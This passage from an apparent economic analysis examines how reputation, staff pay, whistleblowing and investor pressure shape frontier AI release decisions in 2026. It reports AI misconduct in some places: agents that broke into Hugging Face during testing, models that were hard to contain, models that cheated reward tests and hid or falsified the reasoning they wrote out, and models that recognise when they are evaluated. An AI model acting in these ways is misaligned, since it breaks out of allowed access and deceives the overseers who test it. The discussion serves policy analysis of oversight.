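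Customers lost a product they were using when the shutdown happened, some presumably in the middle of projects. The sales Anthropic lost during the shutdown are a cost of regulation. The shutdown harmed Anthropic's reputation only if customers trusted the company less afterwards, for instance because they feared the government might cut off its models again.

Any such loss is hard to find in the accounts. Anthropic's revenue was $11.5 billion in the second quarter, which included the shutdown. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) CFO Krishna Rao Sells 830,000 Shares of Company Stock*, an automated news item, puts revenue in the latest quarter at $16.96 billion, up 47 per cent. The figure is plausible, because Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports an adjusted third-quarter profit of $2.46 billion and a margin of 15 per cent, which imply revenue of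 about $16.4 billion.

Some customers may have stayed with Anthropic by switching to its other models. Others may have signed with a second supplier and sent it only a small part of their work. The second group would have done Anthropic lasting damage, since customers can more easily move work to a supplier they already use, but Anthropic's revenue could still have grown by 47 per cent.

### The fall in Anthropic's shares on 24 November

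On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer with its own listed shares. It sold them at $83 each, and they closed that day at $97.17. On 24 November they fell by 13 per cent at one point, to below $76, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). A fall that large takes well over $100 billion off Anthropic's market value.

The same morning, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some staff feared that executives would put profits first. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

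A connection is possible because the article appeared at 5:45 a.m. in New York, almost four hours before the stock exchange opened. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the shares fell below $83 before the opening, but that early trading could already have reflected the article.

Investors had several other reasons to sell. The shares had been falling since the day after the listing, and the percentages reported on Tuesday imply a Monday close of about $87.50, already 10 per cent below the first close. Late on Monday, a filing disclosed that Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had each sold shares worth more than $280 million. The Straits Times reports that the banks that managed the listing had also used their option to buy extra shares, which removed a possible source of support for the price. The week before, a sell-off in technology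 shares had helped push the main US indices more than 10 per cent below their peaks.

NDTV Profit mentions investors' doubts about AI companies' high valuations and spending on data centres. Only about 6 per cent of Anthropic's shares were available for trading, so a moderate number of sellers could move the price a lot. Up to 315 million shares had become free to sell on the first day, which may have contributed to the fall, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*.

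An event study can't separate these causes with only three days of earlier trading. Large movements were also normal for this share. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the share fell another 8 per cent on Wednesday, when investors were reacting to high inflation and new tariffs. The following week the share rose by more than 5 per cent on one day and about 9 per cent on another.

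Even if the article did cause part of the fall, investors may have trusted Anthropic as much as before and marked down the shares because they expected it to be careful, release fewer models and earn less. That would be almost the opposite of a penalty for being unsafe.

Anthropic's shares fell to a low of $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 by 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Nobody resolved the employees' concerns in those eight days. CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* attributes the earlier losses to worries about returns on AI investment, a brief leadership crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia and the sales by the Amodeis. It doesn't mention safety. The recovery makes a large and lasting penalty unlikely, but gains from other news could have hidden a small one.

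### Do people who distrust a developer leave it?

Surveys suggest that distrust and use can grow together. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, published with KPMG in 2025, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two-thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. The survey came before the incidents of 2026 and asked about AI in general, so it can't show whether OpenAI lost trust to Anthropic. It does show that many people will use a technology they don't trust, perhaps because it saves them time or their employer expects it.

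Business spending reveals more about what incidents cost developers. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), an anonymous post, describes a *Wall Street Journal* chart comparing business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's share of the two companies' total was about 20 per cent in January, rose to almost 60 per cent in the weeks after GPT-6 appeared, and then fell to around 35 per cent. If the description is accurate, businesses shifted spending towards OpenAI within three months of the break-in and shifted it away again when the next model disappointed them.

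The data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers reach many companies' models through one account. Its customers can change models by editing a line or two of code, so they switch far more readily than a bank that has spent a year connecting one developer's agents to its systems. The data are therefore good evidence of what attracts customers who are free to move, which in this case seems to have been the quality of the model. They provide little evidence about customers who would like to leave but can't yet.

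*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 media articles about AI incidents and found an explicit response in 6,893 of them. It sorted the responses into categories that include restrictions on a system, legal action, and avoidance or denial. The dataset is useful for learning how organisations react, but like other lists of incidents, it doesn't measure reputational loss. To estimate that, a researcher would have to match each incident with the company's sales or share price. Until 2026 that was impossible for most frontier developers, because they had no listed shares. Google had them, but AI was only one part of its business.

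A better study would follow the same business customers for a year before and after an incident. It would record how much work each customer gave to rival models, and compare those who knew about the incident with those who didn't. Developers already have part of this data, their customers' spending, but they have little reason to publish it if the results would embarrass them.

### Small, late or hidden

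When a developer's figures stay healthy after an incident, the loss may be small, it may not have arrived yet, or growth may be offsetting it. The most likely explanation varies by case.

| Case | Time passed by December 2026 | Most plausible reading | What could still change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard's error | 3 years 10 months | Small in the end | Almost nothing |
| Gemini's images | 2 years 9 months | Small | Almost nothing |
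| Grok's antisemitic posts | 17 months | Small, apart from a delayed federal deal | Little |
| Grok's sexualized images | 11 months | Small among investors so far | Findings by courts or regulators |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 6 months | Any loss hidden by growth | Contract renewals, another shutdown |
| Hugging Face break-in | Under 5 months | Unclear | Evidence in court, contract renewals, a completed funding round |

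The judgment on the break-in could change with time. A business that signed a one-year contract with OpenAI in June 2026 may be unable to leave before June 2027. California's lawsuit could also make internal messages public long after July. If those messages showed that managers knew about earlier escapes and ignored them, customers would have a reason to doubt OpenAI's honesty as well as its testing. The fraud estimates suggest that doubts about its honesty would cost OpenAI much more than doubts about its testing alone.

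OpenAI could already have lost substantial sales despite its growth. If distrust after the break-in cost it 10 per cent of the sales it would otherwise have had in September, annualized revenue would have been $55.6 billion without the break-in, rather than $50 billion, and growth since July would have been 89 per cent rather than 70 per cent. An outsider who sees only the actual figures cannot tell whether that $5.6 billion a year is missing. OpenAI could estimate the loss better by examining why particular customers left or bought less.

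In the second section's worked example, the company should wait if the trust lost after an incident would cost it more than $25 billion. That is 2 per cent of the value of a company worth $1.25 trillion, the valuation OpenAI is seeking. A change of 2 per cent can't be detected from a funding round, or from a few days of trading in a share that moves by 5 or 10 per cent at a time. Any of the 2026 incidents could therefore have led to a loss big enough to justify a delay without it showing in the figures available so far.

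## How do pay and careers shape what staff say about a release?

The staff who built and tested a model know the most about its faults before launch. Executives rely on them for warnings, and outsiders may never hear of a fault unless a staff member mentions it. But staff also own shares in the company and want to be promoted, and many will later work for a rival, so a warning can cost them money.

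### Shares, vesting and sales

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares. These vest over time, so someone who leaves early gives up the unvested shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) that the company's staff must stay for six months before any shares vest. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its six-month wait to make new recruits less afraid to take risks.

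Unvested shares can become very valuable when a company grows quickly. Suppose someone joined Anthropic in late summer 2025 with a grant of 100,000 shares, vesting evenly over four years. Investors were then paying $14.10 a share, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investment site. The grant was worth $1.4 million at that price and $8.3 million at the November 2026 listing price of $83. After 15 months, this person would have earned less than a third of the shares and would lose about $5.7 million by leaving.

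Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no public market. Developers therefore hold tender offers, in which staff can sell some of their shares. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20 per cent of the shares held by current and former staff with at least two years' service, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold shares worth $6.6 billion to investors.

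Anthropic's staff have been able to sell shares on the stock market, within limits, since 19 November 2026. A lock-up usually stops insiders from selling for three to six months after a listing. Anthropic's ends in stages. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* gives the terms for staff, and Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the terms for the seven co-founders.

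| Who | How much they may sell | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10% of their shares | The day of the listing |
| Staff | Another 35% | After the first results, in early 2027 |
| Co-founders | Up to 29% of the shares under lock-up | After the results for early 2027, or mid-May at the latest |
| Co-founders | The rest | After the third-quarter results for 2027, or mid-November at the latest |

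More shares become free to sell on four dates between 15 December and 2 February. Reports differ on whether staff can sell then. Financial Express includes them among the eligible holders, but Mint mentions only the two openings in the table.

After those openings, most staff can sell only under a written plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They must draw up the plan during a five-day window around quarterly results, and many must then wait 60 days to sell, according to IT之家's *卖股票必须提前 30 天写书面计划*, a Chinese report on the rules. This makes it hard for staff to sell in response to something they have just learned at work, but someone with a sale planned for 1 June may still hope that bad news comes out after that date.

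Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* relays estimates from Hill.com, a marketplace for private shares, that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 staff each hold shares worth more than $1 million. By the same estimates, about 2,800 hold more than $10 million and nearly 600 hold more than $100 million. Staff can't yet spend most of this paper wealth.

### Two engineers and one launch

In the second section's worked example, an early release gains the company $1 billion but carries a 4 per cent chance of an incident that outsiders discover, which would cost the company $30 billion. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and two engineers, Ana and Ben, each own $10 million of its shares. The launch is in January, and outsiders would discover any incident in July.

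The early launch adds $10,000 to the value of each engineer's shares. An incident would take off $300,000, and a 4% chance of one makes the expected loss $12,000. Ana can sell all her shares in March, keeping the $10,000 and avoiding the loss, so her shares give her a reason to favour the launch. Ben can't sell until the autumn, so he bears the whole expected loss and would be $2,000 better off on average if the company waited.

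Anthropic's staff fall between the two. Someone who sold 10 per cent at the listing, and sells another 35 per cent after the first results, would still own 61 per cent of their January holding in July. The expected loss on those shares is about $7,300, less than the $10,000 gain, so this person would also profit from an early launch.

None of these amounts would matter much to someone with $10 million, but unvested shares matter far more. If Ben also had $5.7 million of unvested shares, like the recruit described above, and objecting to the launch carried a 1 per cent chance of losing his job, his expected loss from objecting would be $57,000. He could expect to gain only $2,000 from a delay, and only if he persuaded the company. Pay gives Ben a much stronger reason to keep quiet than to argue for waiting, even though the lock-up has aligned his shares with the company's long-run interest.

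This calculation assumes that an objection can put a job at risk. Reporting faults is part of a tester's job, and a good manager will reward it. The calculation applies better to someone who keeps objecting after the chief executive has decided, or who talks to a journalist.

### The founders' sales and their pledge

Dario Amodei sold 3.4 million shares in the listing for about $280 million, according to *Anthropic Aktie*. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* reports that he had about 240.6 million shares and that five of the other six co-founders had slightly more. He therefore sold 1.4 per cent of his holding, and Daniela Amodei's sale was about as large.

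Neither sale shows that the seller expected trouble. Someone with almost $20 billion in one company has ordinary reasons to sell a little, such as taxes, gifts or spreading risk. Anyone who feared an incident would presumably want to sell much more than 1.4 per cent. But founders can rarely choose freely how much to sell in a listing, so the small amount doesn't prove confidence either.

The co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. This makes personal luxury a less likely motive, although a fifth of Dario Amodei's holding would still be worth about $4 billion. The pledge doesn't make a founder more patient, because it reduces their gain from an early launch and their share of any later loss by the same proportion. A founder may also still care about the full value of the shares because they want the charities to receive as much as possible.

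The date on which founders can sell their shares affects the comparison more than the pledge does. The chief executive in the worked example discounts future losses by 10 per cent. An executive who still held every share when the incident surfaced would weigh a loss of $1.08 billion against the $1 billion gain, and so would delay the release. An executive who had already sold 29 per cent, the most that Anthropic's founders can sell from about May 2027, would weigh a loss of only $0.77 billion and go ahead with it.

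Anthropic also matches gifts of shares by its staff. Those who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and the company adds three for each one they give, according to Mint. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, with a one-for-one match. Someone who gives 1,000 shares under the older terms sends 4,000 to charity, so even staff who don't want to be rich may care a great deal about the share price.

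### What helps a career

At least four in five of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined within the previous 21 months, as the company had grown from fewer than 1,000 people at the end of 2024 to about 5,300. People also move between rivals. Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder with the largest holding, worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI again before he helped to start the company. Competition for researchers is intense. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive said he was exaggerating.

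Developers publish little about how they choose whom to promote, so we can only infer how career incentives affect release decisions. Holmström's model of career concerns suggests that a launch helps a career immediately while blame comes later, if at all, and frequent job changes should strengthen that effect. Staff can't easily take credit for a delay, because nobody can show what would have happened without it. With so many companies hiring, even someone who had a part in a bad launch could probably find another job.

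Demand for AI staff also makes it less risky for them to object. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and publicly complained that safety had come second to products. He joined Anthropic within two weeks. A less well-known junior engineer with the same complaint might have had a harder time finding another job.

Safety researchers have a different reputation to protect. Their next employer may be a university, a government institute or an evaluator such as METR, and any of these will want to be able to trust their judgment. A researcher who had approved a model that then caused serious harm would find it hard to explain that decision to them.

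Safety staff can sometimes take public credit for a delay. After OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But safety staff also have a reason to avoid false alarms, since colleagues stop listening to someone who objects to every launch. They own shares like other staff, so they also lose money if they leave.

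### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Some developers have had more direct ways to keep people quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused, or who later broke the promise, could lose equity that had already vested, whereas ordinary vesting puts only unvested equity at risk.

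Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman said that he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The threat may still have kept people quiet, because OpenAI had no need to take equity from those who stayed silent. The company dropped the terms and released most former staff from their promises.

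OpenAI also controlled who could take part in its tender offers, which gave it power over former staff who had no other way to sell their shares. In June 2024 it promised to treat them like current staff. A stock market listing weakens this kind of control because former staff can sell on the open market once the lock-up on their shares ends.

In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to protect staff who go public after other routes have failed. Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously.

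### What staff did in 2026

In July 2026 AI staff published another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the same theme in an essay. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), quoted the essay's warning that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Staff risk little by agreeing in public with their chief executive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's listing documents as showing that it doesn't intend to slow down alone, so staff would risk more by asking it to slow down regardless of what its rivals do.

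#### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI and only four months at Anthropic, but the headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) attributes all three years to Anthropic.

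He left two months before his first Anthropic shares were due to vest in early November, shortly before the listing. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned OpenAI equity, which could in principle rise in value if a rival were harmed, but he attacked OpenAI as well.

Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, but not that Anthropic's release decisions were careless, which he didn't claim. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was concerned about the future, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. He had worked on pre-training, so he may have seen little of how executives decide on a launch.

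Hubinger replied in public that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He also said that the company was trying its best and that today's models don't pose a risk of extinction. Hubinger kept his job, so a senior researcher at Anthropic can say alarming things about AI in general. His case doesn't show whether an engineer could say that a particular model shouldn't go on sale.

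#### The reports from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Concern had been growing for some time. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who in August described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Mills's report on the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI followed on 24 November and drew on more than two dozen sources.

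The sources described models that were hard, and sometimes impossible, to contain in internal tests. Models learn partly by trial and error, earning rewards for passing tests, and more capable ones get better at cheating. Testers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Some of the newest models hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

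People with direct knowledge of what releasing the models could mean feared that executives would put profits first, and several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic also repeated that it might slow down or hold back, and said it had delayed pre-training a recent model while it improved security.

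Anthropic's point about internal use is sound, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time. But neither reply, as reported, addresses the charge that executives were out of touch, which a spokesperson could hardly settle anyway. The delay in pre-training is better evidence than a general assurance, because the company lost time by it.

### How much weight the warnings deserve

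The people who speak out are a small minority. Axios counted at least ten people who had left leading AI companies over safety by June 2025, according to Holod's *СМИ* (2025). Two dozen people would be about half of 1 per cent of Anthropic's staff alone, and some of the sources for the November report may not have been employees. Journalists also hear mainly from people who want to talk, and a researcher who thinks the latest model is fine has no reason to call a reporter.

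Silence is just as hard to interpret, because an employee with $5.7 million of unvested stock might have all of Coxon's fears and say nothing. Resignations also leave the remaining staff less worried on average, because the people who worry most leave. A company could look more united after each departure even if its models had become more dangerous.

Recruitment also makes staff opinion harder to interpret. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements about how to build AI, and their company has attracted people who already thought the technology dangerous. Widespread fear among its staff may reflect whom the company hires as much as what they have seen at work. A change in opinion among the same people would be stronger evidence that they are responding to what they see. According to IBTimes UK, the AI commentator Andrew Curran says attitudes among the laboratory staff he knows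 began to shift in June, but this is one person's impression.

An anonymous survey would be more useful than any of these accounts. Shortly before a model's launch, someone outside the company could ask all the staff who had worked on it whether they would release it and how likely they thought a serious incident was. Comparing their answers with what happened over many launches would show whether the worried minority had judged the risks better than the executives. Representative Greg Casar of Texas has called for the public to hear directly from the employees behind the November report. A hearing would identify who made the claims and add detail, but it would again include only those willing to speak.

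The warnings that executives will put profits before safety also concern harm to the public more than harm to the company's reputation. Executives who put profits first give too little weight to society's interest, but they could still estimate the company's own reputational loss correctly. In the reported comments, no one claims that executives misjudged how many customers an incident would drive away.

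### Legal protection

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such concerns, and must update the person who made the report each month on their response.

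The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which might have left out a pre-training researcher such as Coxon. It applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but not to journalists. The act's threshold for a catastrophic risk is about as high as the one in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so a tester worried about a chatbot's advice to distressed users could be right and still have no claim under these provisions.

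Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees in general when they report a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. European Union whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Anthropic's listing brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. That could help someone who knew that the company had lied to investors about its safeguards, but not someone who merely thought a launch was unwise.

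Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect staff and contractors across the United States who report AI dangers or security flaws. It would also bar employers from making them waive that protection. Even with a strong law, a dismissed engineer might wait years for a ruling, and a company can withhold a promotion without saying why.

### Changing how staff are paid

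A developer could make its staff keep their shares for longer. In the example of the two engineers, a rule that Ana must hold hers until the autumn would turn her $10,000 gain from an early launch into an expected loss of $2,000. She would then have a financial reason to oppose the early launch, but the sum is too small to make her confront a manager. Holding periods have more effect on founders and senior executives, who decide on the launch and don't need courage to be heard.

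Pay could also depend directly on safety. In 2024, after Chinese and Russian hackers had broken into its systems, Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security and made security part of every employee's performance review. The hard part for an AI developer is choosing what to measure. If everyone loses a bonus when an incident becomes known, an engineer who reports one costs all their colleagues money. A bonus for reporting near misses avoids that problem, though it may produce many trivial reports.

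A third possibility is to reduce what people lose when they object. A company could let someone who leaves over a serious safety concern keep the shares due to vest in the following year. For the recruit with 100,000 shares, that would be 25,000 shares worth about $2.1 million, which would reduce the cost of leaving from $5.7 million to $3.6 million. Some people who were already planning to leave would claim a safety concern to keep their shares, so someone independent of both the company and the employee would have to judge which concerns were serious.

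## What do investors and the need for funding reward?

Releasing a model late costs both the company and its staff money. Developers have promised to pay suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors have bought shares in the developers on the assumption that sales will keep growing fast.

### Bills that fall due whatever happens

Frontier developers buy computing power years before they know which models it will produce. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing power and owns part of the company. By late 2026, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter. At that rate, the $20 billion it was trying to raise would last about four and a half months.

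Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but about $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge, mainly because loans that lenders can exchange for shares became more valuable as the company did.

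The contracts Anthropic has signed are a heavier burden. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives their total and the amount due in the first year, and dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026) gives the amount due by the end of 2030.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| All purchase commitments and leases, many of them running to 2045 | $900.9bn |
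| Part that falls before the end of 2030 | $451.6bn |
| Part due in the year to September 2027 | $70.7bn |
| Annualized revenue at the end of October 2026 | About $81bn |
| Cash after the November listing | About $230bn |

Between October 2027 and the end of 2030 the payments average about $117 billion a year, so Anthropic can't meet them from its present sales and has to grow, borrow or sell more shares. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The SpaceXAI contracts alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, citing Reuters, reports that when the commitments stood at $518 billion, about 80 per cent of them were ones Anthropic either could not cancel or had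 to pay for whether or not it used the capacity.

Customers have promised much less. Most pay for what they use, and many of the largest have no long-term contract. Anthropic told investors that if growth slowed, these fixed costs could leave it short of cash and at greater risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

That danger isn't immediate. The company's cash would cover all the committed payments for more than two years even if it sold nothing, not counting salaries and other costs. OpenAI has less time because its losses are larger.

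### What a two-month delay could cost

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. Suppose all of this growth depends on new models, and a two-month release delay stops it for two months. By the end of the delay, annualized revenue would be $20 billion lower than without it, and the company would have lost about $1.7 billion in sales. If it then took six months to close the gap at a steady rate, it would lose another $5 billion.

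Anthropic pays for much of its computing power regardless, so most of the missing $6.7 billion would be cash. In the second section's worked example, an early release gained only $1 billion. With the same 4 per cent chance of an incident that outsiders trace to the company, waiting would serve Anthropic's interest only if the incident would cost it more than about $167 billion in trust. That is 13 per cent of the $1.3 trillion it was worth after its first day of trading, a far larger share than British companies lost for harming their customers and about half the share that the accounting frauds cost.

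These assumptions exaggerate the cost of delay, because customers keep using existing models and Anthropic usually has several new ones in development. If only a quarter of the growth depended on the delayed model, the gain from releasing early would be about $1.7 billion, and the delay would be financially worthwhile if an incident would cost the company more than $42 billion, or 3.2 per cent of its value.

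Investors could cut the company's valuation by much more than the lost sales, depending on how they interpret the delay. An investor who expects all its future profits to arrive two months late, and who requires a return of 10 per cent a year, would value the company about 1.6 per cent lower, a drop of $21 billion. But at $1.3 trillion, the company was worth 16 times its annualized revenue. An investor who multiplied the missing $20 billion by 16 would value it $320 billion lower.

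Growth forecasts encourage the second kind of reasoning. Before the listing, Anthropic's owners hoped for a valuation of more than $2 trillion, based on a forecast that revenue would reach $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to Dagens PS' *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. To meet that forecast, Anthropic would have to more than double its revenue in about two years, which leaves little room for a poor quarter.

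A listing also creates a deadline. Bankers regarded the week of 16 November as the last practical one before the American holidays, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). On 9 November, the day before it announced a price range for its shares, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 and said both had passed rigorous safety tests. The timing would have suited a company that wanted to show investors a new product, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic shortened the tests to release them by then.

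### How share prices respond to new models

Until recently, researchers could study the stock market's response to new models only through other companies' share prices. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) compared US companies whose staff do a lot of work that generative AI could do with companies whose staff do little such work. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, shares in the first group returned about 0.4 percentage points more per day than shares in the second. A release can also lower other companies' market value. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion, or 17 per cent, of its market value as investors reacted to a cheap and capable model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

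The prospect of fewer or later models affects share prices too. AI shares fell sharply after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Dagens PS reports. But his proposal covered the whole industry, and many of the listed companies sell chips and data centres to AI developers, so they would lose orders if every developer slowed down. When Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic itself on 30 November, its shares reached a record within three days. Other news may have lifted them, but the announcement didn't cause a collapse.

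A release that disappoints customers can hurt growth even if it causes no incident. The blog thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to its models comparing less well with OpenAI's. Revenue still rose by about 45 per cent in three months, which the blog describes as not good.

None of these reactions shows how investors value safety. Investors respond to what a model can do and what it costs, and the share price would probably move by the same amount whether the developer had tested the model for two weeks or two months, because investors usually can't tell the difference on launch day. A better study would compare delays that a developer attributed to a safety problem with delays it attributed to a shortage of computing power. If the share price fell less after the safety delays, investors would be giving the company some credit for caution.

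### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus that lists risk factors, meaning things that could harm its business. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. They take up 38 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

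Anthropic says there that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It doesn't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will notice every capability it ought to restrict, and it warns that mistakes could damage its brand and finances. It also warns that its models might improve faster than its safety measures, which would make incidents, government intervention and "reputational harm" more likely.

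Some dangers may appear only after launch. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that Anthropic might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". That expense is separate from any loss of trust, and it strengthens the case for testing before release. But Anthropic said in an earlier draft that a model's safety is hard to assess when the model recognises that it is being evaluated.

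Anthropic also says in the prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and lead to public anger and sweeping regulation. Tirole's theory of collective reputation predicts the same. If Anthropic believes this, it has a reason to want rivals to be careful and to support rules that bind them. It also has slightly less reason to be careful itself, because its caution can't protect it from an incident at OpenAI or xAI.

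Anthropic gave investors a mixed message about whether safety pays. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company's draft filing expressed a belief that the market would reward safe systems, but described the return on safety spending as unclear. Both can be true, since a company may expect a reward without knowing its size. The draft also tied revenue to new models and called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. An investor who read the draft would have a stronger reason to expect money from the next launch than from the next safety test.

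Anthropic disclosed that it used about 6 per cent of its research computing power for safety work in a sample week in July. That figure is a poor measure of how carefully the company releases models, because a test that needs little computing power may still take staff weeks.

thezvi's close reading finds that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The blog also reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that it will fall behind its rivals if it fails. Investors who accept that plan have bought a share in going faster.

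### Why investors bought the shares anyway

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. The Irish Times reports that about half of the institutional accounts that asked for shares received none, and that investors traded $86 billion of shares on the first day. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that trading opened at $111.50, 34 per cent above the sale price.

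The overnight jump of a third in the share price doesn't show that investors ignored the risks, though they may have. Anthropic had published its warnings weeks earlier, so something other than a new assessment of AI safety was driving the price. People who couldn't get shares in the offering had to buy them from someone who did, and an investor can be aware of a danger and still buy in the hope of selling at a profit by the afternoon.

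But a correct price would barely reflect the risk, so strong demand doesn't prove that anyone ignored it. Suppose an incident that harmed its customers would cost Anthropic 2.31 per cent of its value, as such incidents cost the British companies. That is about $30 billion of its $1.3 trillion. A 4 per cent chance of that loss on one launch would lower the company's expected value by $1.2 billion, or nine cents on a $97 share. Even if the loss were a quarter of the company's value, as in the accounting frauds, the same chance would lower the share price by only about a dollar, while the shares moved by several dollars on many ordinary days.

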